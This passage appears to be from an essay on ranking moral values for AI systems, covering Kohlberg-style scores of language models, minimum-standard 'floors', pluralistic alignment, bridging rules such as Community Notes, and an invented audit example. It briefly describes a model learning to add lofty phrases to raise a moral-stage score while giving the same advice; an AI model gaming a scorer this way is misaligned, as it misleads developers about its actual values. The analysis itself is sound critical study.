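Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may be circular, since the highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say. As a partial check, they point to a model tuned for programming, which had presumably received less training in moral language. They say it used fewer moral terms and had a lower average stage. But its average of 5.33 was higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and well above the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size from the same company. The check supports their claim about vocabulary better than their claim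 about stages.

A model's high score on a test of moral maturity, such as the Defining Issues Test (DIT), is poor evidence of good values. If a test favours educated people and liberals, as the evidence suggests the DIT partly does, a high score may mean only that the model writes like an educated liberal. Models have also very probably read textbooks that explain Kohlberg's stages and give sample answers to the Heinz dilemma. A person who had studied the scoring manual could do well too, and nobody would take her score as evidence of her character.

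### Training models to reach a higher stage

A developer could use the stages as a training goal, rewarding a model whenever a scorer places its answer higher. Current models already average between stages 5 and 6, so they have little room to improve. A model could also earn a higher score without changing its advice. Suppose it advises Heinz to ask a charity for the money. If adding "because every person has equal dignity" raises the score, the model will learn to add the phrase and still give the same advice.

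An and Du (2025) tested a different kind of training in *MoralReason*, rewarding models for reasoning within a chosen ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. Kasat and colleagues report that the improvement can carry over to cases outside the training data. This shows that training can change how models handle moral problems, but not that moving up Kohlberg's stages would make them wiser.

Kasat and colleagues suggest catching models that have learned only the language by testing them on dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer supports the wrong action. This is sensible if people with different outlooks agree on which action is wrong. Otherwise the designers' verdicts would decide which models pass.

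Training models to score at higher stages could also make them worse at the kind of moral advice that the scale undervalues. For example, the men whom people in Kokwet trusted to settle quarrels talked about relationships and scored mostly at stage 3. A model rewarded for reaching stage 6 would learn to talk about universal duties instead, even when someone asked how to keep a friend.

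## Designing a ranking that can answer the charges

Anyone who designs a ranking modeled on the moral graph must choose what to rank, how high to set the standard, whose agreement to require, who may object, and what the result may be used to decide. Each choice can help answer some of the charges but also has drawbacks.

### Rank arguments instead of people

The DIT scores people, giving Nora 45 and Paul 20. A designer could rank their arguments instead. Paul can drop a weak argument about Heinz, and judges who don't know he made it can't mark it down for his party or his lack of a degree. This makes a low rank much less insulting and partly answers the charge of elitism.

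Ranking arguments rather than people doesn't protect an outlook whose arguments all rank low. An adviser that puts every appeal to scripture at the bottom will treat devout users much as if it had ranked the users themselves. The method also misses people who act well but can't explain why, which was Shweder's complaint about interviews.

### Judge a change by the outlook's own standards

The chapter of the *Xunzi* that puts justice above obedience to one's father judges Confucian sons by Confucian standards. Designers could do the same for every outlook and ask whether someone has become a better Confucian or a better Baptist by standards that other Confucians or Baptists accept. That would answer the devout reader's complaint about Richard's scores.

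But people can become worse while improving by their own standards. Suppose a segregationist has always let his family's cook eat at his table. He notices that this is inconsistent with his views and sends her to the kitchen. By the standards of his outlook, he has corrected a mistake. Members of an outlook also disagree about its standards, which brings back Lukes's worry about who speaks for them. And the method can't help when a Baptist and a Confucian have to share one system.

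### Set a floor instead of a ladder

A floor for AI values would be a minimum standard. It would exclude some conduct and leave everything above it unranked, as a driving examiner fails dangerous drivers but doesn't rank the others.

Kazeev and Phan propose such a floor in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026). They oppose training AI systems on people's combined preferences because they think many widespread preferences keep societies poor, corrupt or unhappy. About nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections is common, and 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Those figures show what people think happens, not necessarily what they approve of. More relevantly, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking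 a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

The proposed floor has one goal and three constraints. The goal is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, judged by results instead of approval. The constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and the system may not violate them to get better results. For example, it couldn't exaggerate a drug's benefits, even if that kept a patient taking it. Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want a system to adapt to local conventions, such as language and formality, and to real conflicts of value, such as individual freedom against family duty.

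They anticipate the charge of parochialism and concede that any defence of their floor comes from within a tradition. They answer that each part of the floor can be checked against a benchmark other than public opinion: accuracy against facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably.

This makes the floor easier to check but doesn't justify it. Suppose a family wants an assistant to tell a dying grandmother that she will recover, because they think the truth would be cruel. The benchmark can show that the assistant would be lying, but not whether the lie would be wrong. A government could just as objectively measure how closely an assistant follows the rulings of the country's clergy.

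Their second argument is stronger. Almost any plan, from building a mosque to starting a company, goes better with accurate information and predictable rules, so people with very different aims have reason to want both. This gives the floor a basis that doesn't depend on one culture's idea of a good life.

A floor that everyone has reason to want may be too low for its designers. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to refuse to endorse caste segregation. They also say that a system should adapt to local views where no external benchmark settles a question and neither side breaches the floor. If officials apply a caste rule predictably, and the system describes it accurately, the four requirements don't clearly exclude the rule. Kazeev and Phan could reply that a caste rule isn't impersonal, as they think the rule of law requires. But that reading of "impersonal" assumes that people have equal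 standing whatever their birth. That principle is well worth defending, but it needs a moral argument, and critics call principles of this kind parochial.

So the floor is still open to the charge, but less so than a ladder. It limits what the system does without grading users, and it ranks far fewer outlooks below others.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Designers still have to decide how a system should handle disagreements above the floor. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a system to represent many values. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly father into a care home.

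| Form | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives all the reasonable answers | Someone decides which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a particular perspective when asked, such as a Confucian one | Someone decides which perspectives to allow, and the system may stereotype them |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Someone chooses the population, and the system repeats its common prejudices |

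The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. None of the three forms requires a maturity ranking, but each needs some limit. Sorensen and colleagues accept that designers may have to exclude hateful views.

They also found signs that ordinary alignment training works against the third form. They compared early language models' answers to opinion questions with those of people in the United States, using a measure that is 0 when the two distributions match. Training raised the score from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. Developers have since replaced those models, but the result shows how a model can lose minority opinions without anyone ranking them low.

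Later work has focused on building and measuring these forms. Earlier researchers combined several models to produce a range of views, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do it. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two new tests of coverage. OvertonBench uses human judgements to measure how many viewpoints a model represents, and PluralEval extracts opinions from crowd discussions and checks which appear in the model's answers.

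Someone still has to supply the list of views for such a test. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the list depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible.

Steering has a different problem, which is that a model might give the answers a Confucian would give without weighing the same considerations, and the difference might appear only in a new case. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's decision policy and found that, in one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the process were about equally accurate in their final answers.

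### Require agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging methods reward a statement for winning support from people who normally disagree. The simplest version, which this section calls the group-minimum rule, scores a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. If 90 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree, the statement scores 40.

X, the social media platform, uses a subtler method for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. It learns from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, and gives every rater and every note a position on a line. It then fits this model:

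predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's position × note's position)

Suppose the two camps have positions of +1 and −1, and a note has a position of 0.4. The last term adds 0.4 for raters in the first camp and subtracts 0.4 for those in the second. That term therefore accounts for the note's one-sided support, which doesn't raise its general appeal. X publishes the note only if its general appeal is high.

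*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a case study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, offers some of the most striking evidence for bridging. More than 100 peacebuilders took part in online dialogues between April and July 2024. The organisers used both bridging methods to pick out shared ideas, had a language model draft statements from them, and put the drafts to a vote. Every final statement had at least 84 percent support on each side. The participants already worked for peace, so the result doesn't show that Israelis and Palestinians in general agree.

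Showing people such content may not change them much. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms by altering the social media feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. Across the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The algorithm closest to bridging promoted posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and its effect wasn't statistically significant on its own. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall.

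*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) examined four sets of votes from Polis, an online tool for public discussion, and found no stable tendency for ambiguous statements to win more support across groups. This is reassuring about the votes, because critics might expect bridging to favour vague statements that everyone can read in their own way. But a value can also lose its content before anyone votes, as happened to the Christian participant's card in the moral graph.

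A bigger drawback is that true statements can fail to win enough agreement. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites a report which found that 74 percent of accurate notes correcting election misinformation weren't published for this reason. The same thing can happen to a wise statement about how to live.

The method also depends on finding the right disagreements. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 213 million ratings of Community Notes and found a second line of disagreement besides left and right, which they tentatively interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been unhelpful. But a model with one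 line records only that a note has low appeal, not that one side of the second dispute supports it.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A family can afford university for only one child, and a parent asks an AI adviser whether to send the son or the daughter. The designers want to know which of two values is wiser:

- Value A is to judge each child by ability and wishes, whatever their sex.
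- Value B is to put the son first, because his parents will depend on him in old age.

Two hundred raters must each choose one value. Most live in the company's home country, and the rest live in a second country where it sells the adviser.

| Group | Raters | Choose A | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters | 120 | 96 | 80 |
| Right-wing voters | 80 | 44 | 55 |
| Graduates | 150 | 114 | 76 |
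| Non-graduates | 50 | 26 | 52 |
| Home country | 160 | 128 | 80 |
| Second country | 40 | 12 | 30 |
| Everyone | 200 | 140 | 70 |

Under majority rule, a value counts as wiser if more than 50 percent of raters favor it, so A wins with 70 percent. But that figure depends heavily on whom the designers invited. If half the raters came from each country, and the share favoring A within each stayed the same, A would get 55 percent. If more than 60 percent of the raters came from the second country, B would win.

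Under the group-minimum rule, A scores only 30 percent, its share in the second country, and fails. B also fails, with only 20 percent, its share among left-wing voters. The audit therefore ranks neither value above the other, and the adviser might present both, which would harm daughters whose parents then choose the son.

A simple bridging rule might reverse that result. Suppose the system has learned that its raters disagree mainly along party lines, as it may well do when four-fifths of them come from one country. If the two parties' voters sit at +1 and −1 and all raters are equally lenient, A's support of 80 and 55 percent splits into a general appeal of 67.5 and a one-sided part of 12.5. A passes because it appeals to both parties. The opposition in the second country is not visible in the verdict, because it only slightly lowers A's overall appeal.

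Designers can also choose a rule between the average and the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas in which one setting controls how much the least satisfied people count. For the two countries' shares, the lowest setting gives the average, 55 percent. A middle setting multiplies the two shares and takes the square root, giving √(0.8 × 0.3), or 49 percent. The highest setting gives the minimum, 30 percent. So A passes at the lowest setting and narrowly fails at the middle one. Polis also multiplies support across groups, a choice that *Community by Design* (2025) calls largely ad hoc.

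### The veto and who gets it

The group-minimum rule gives every group a veto. Twenty of the 40 raters in the second country, a tenth of the whole panel, could block any value, even out of contempt for girls. But the same veto can also stop a prejudiced majority. If 70 percent of a panel had chosen B, women could have blocked it, provided the auditors counted them as a group. The auditors didn't do so in this audit, although the question was about sons and daughters.

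Adding more groups also makes it more likely that support will fall below half in at least one of them by chance. If A really has 70 percent support in every group, and the auditors divide 200 raters into 20 separate groups of ten, the probability of this is 62 percent. Konya and colleagues used the Community Notes method alongside the group minimum partly for this reason.

Before accepting or overriding a veto, the auditors should ask the 28 objectors why they chose B. Some may say that their country has no state pension and that a married daughter's wages go to her husband's family, which the raters at home may not have known. Others may say that education is wasted on girls.

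Swapping the people in a case can help tell these reasons apart. Neuman proposes testing whether principles remain defensible when the identities of the people affected change. The auditors could ask the objectors to imagine that daughters, not sons, support their parents. Suppose 20 of them would then send the daughter and 8 would still send the son. The 20 seem to worry about old age, whereas the 8 favour sons as such. Leaving out those 8 would raise A's support in the second country only to 12 out of 32, or 37.5 percent, so prejudice doesn't fully explain the veto.

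If the auditors left them out, they would be applying their own floor, that a child's sex shouldn't count, and they should publish that floor. They could also redraft A so that the adviser helps the family plan for the parents' old age, and then hold another vote. If 24 of the 40 now accepted A and nobody else changed their vote, A would pass under all three rules.

### Let people object, and limit what a rank decides

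The raters in the second country also need a way to challenge the verdict. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators dispute it. But they also call the floor non-negotiable, and they distrust negotiations with people whose values violate it. Someone who defends hiring through family connections could file an objection, but it isn't clear what argument could succeed. Designers can fix this by stating in advance what would change a ranking, such as evidence that following the higher value harms people in her country, and by letting someone outside the company decide.

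An open process can attract organised campaigns. On Community Notes, the most active 1 percent of raters cast 23 percent of the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups manipulated which notes appeared. Reviewers should therefore judge objections by their reasons and evidence, and give little weight to how many people sent them.

Even a fair ranking shouldn't decide everything. If A ranks above B, the adviser could raise A first and explain why, but it shouldn't refuse to help parents who prefer B or give their votes less weight in the next audit. The ranking could also expire after two years unless a new audit confirmed it, so the rankers couldn't keep B low just by declining to review it. If A really is wiser, only recommending it will do some harm, because some parents will reject the advice and their daughters will miss university. A system that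 awards scholarships can't leave the choice to each family, so its rule should come from an elected body, which voters can remove.

### Signs that an audit has gone wrong

Some failures are visible from outside, if the designers publish their methods:

- The auditors chose the groups after seeing the votes. With enough ways to divide 200 people, they can usually find a group that objects, or avoid showing one that does.
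- A group is missing or tiny. Notes in Greek script get about half as many ratings as the typical Community Note, and X publishes fewer of them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the gap disappears after adjusting for the number of ratings.
- The supporters of a value don't recognise the version that people voted on.
- Language models stood in for human raters, and nobody compared their judgements with those of people who hold the outlooks concerned. Neuman warns that training can give models a habit of calm compromise, which can make several incompatible positions look like one consensus.
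- The verdict changes when the auditors swap the sexes, parties or religions in the case, and nobody can explain why the swap should matter.
- Many people have objected over several years, and no objection has ever changed a criterion. The criteria might be perfect, but it is more likely that nobody with the power to change them is listening.
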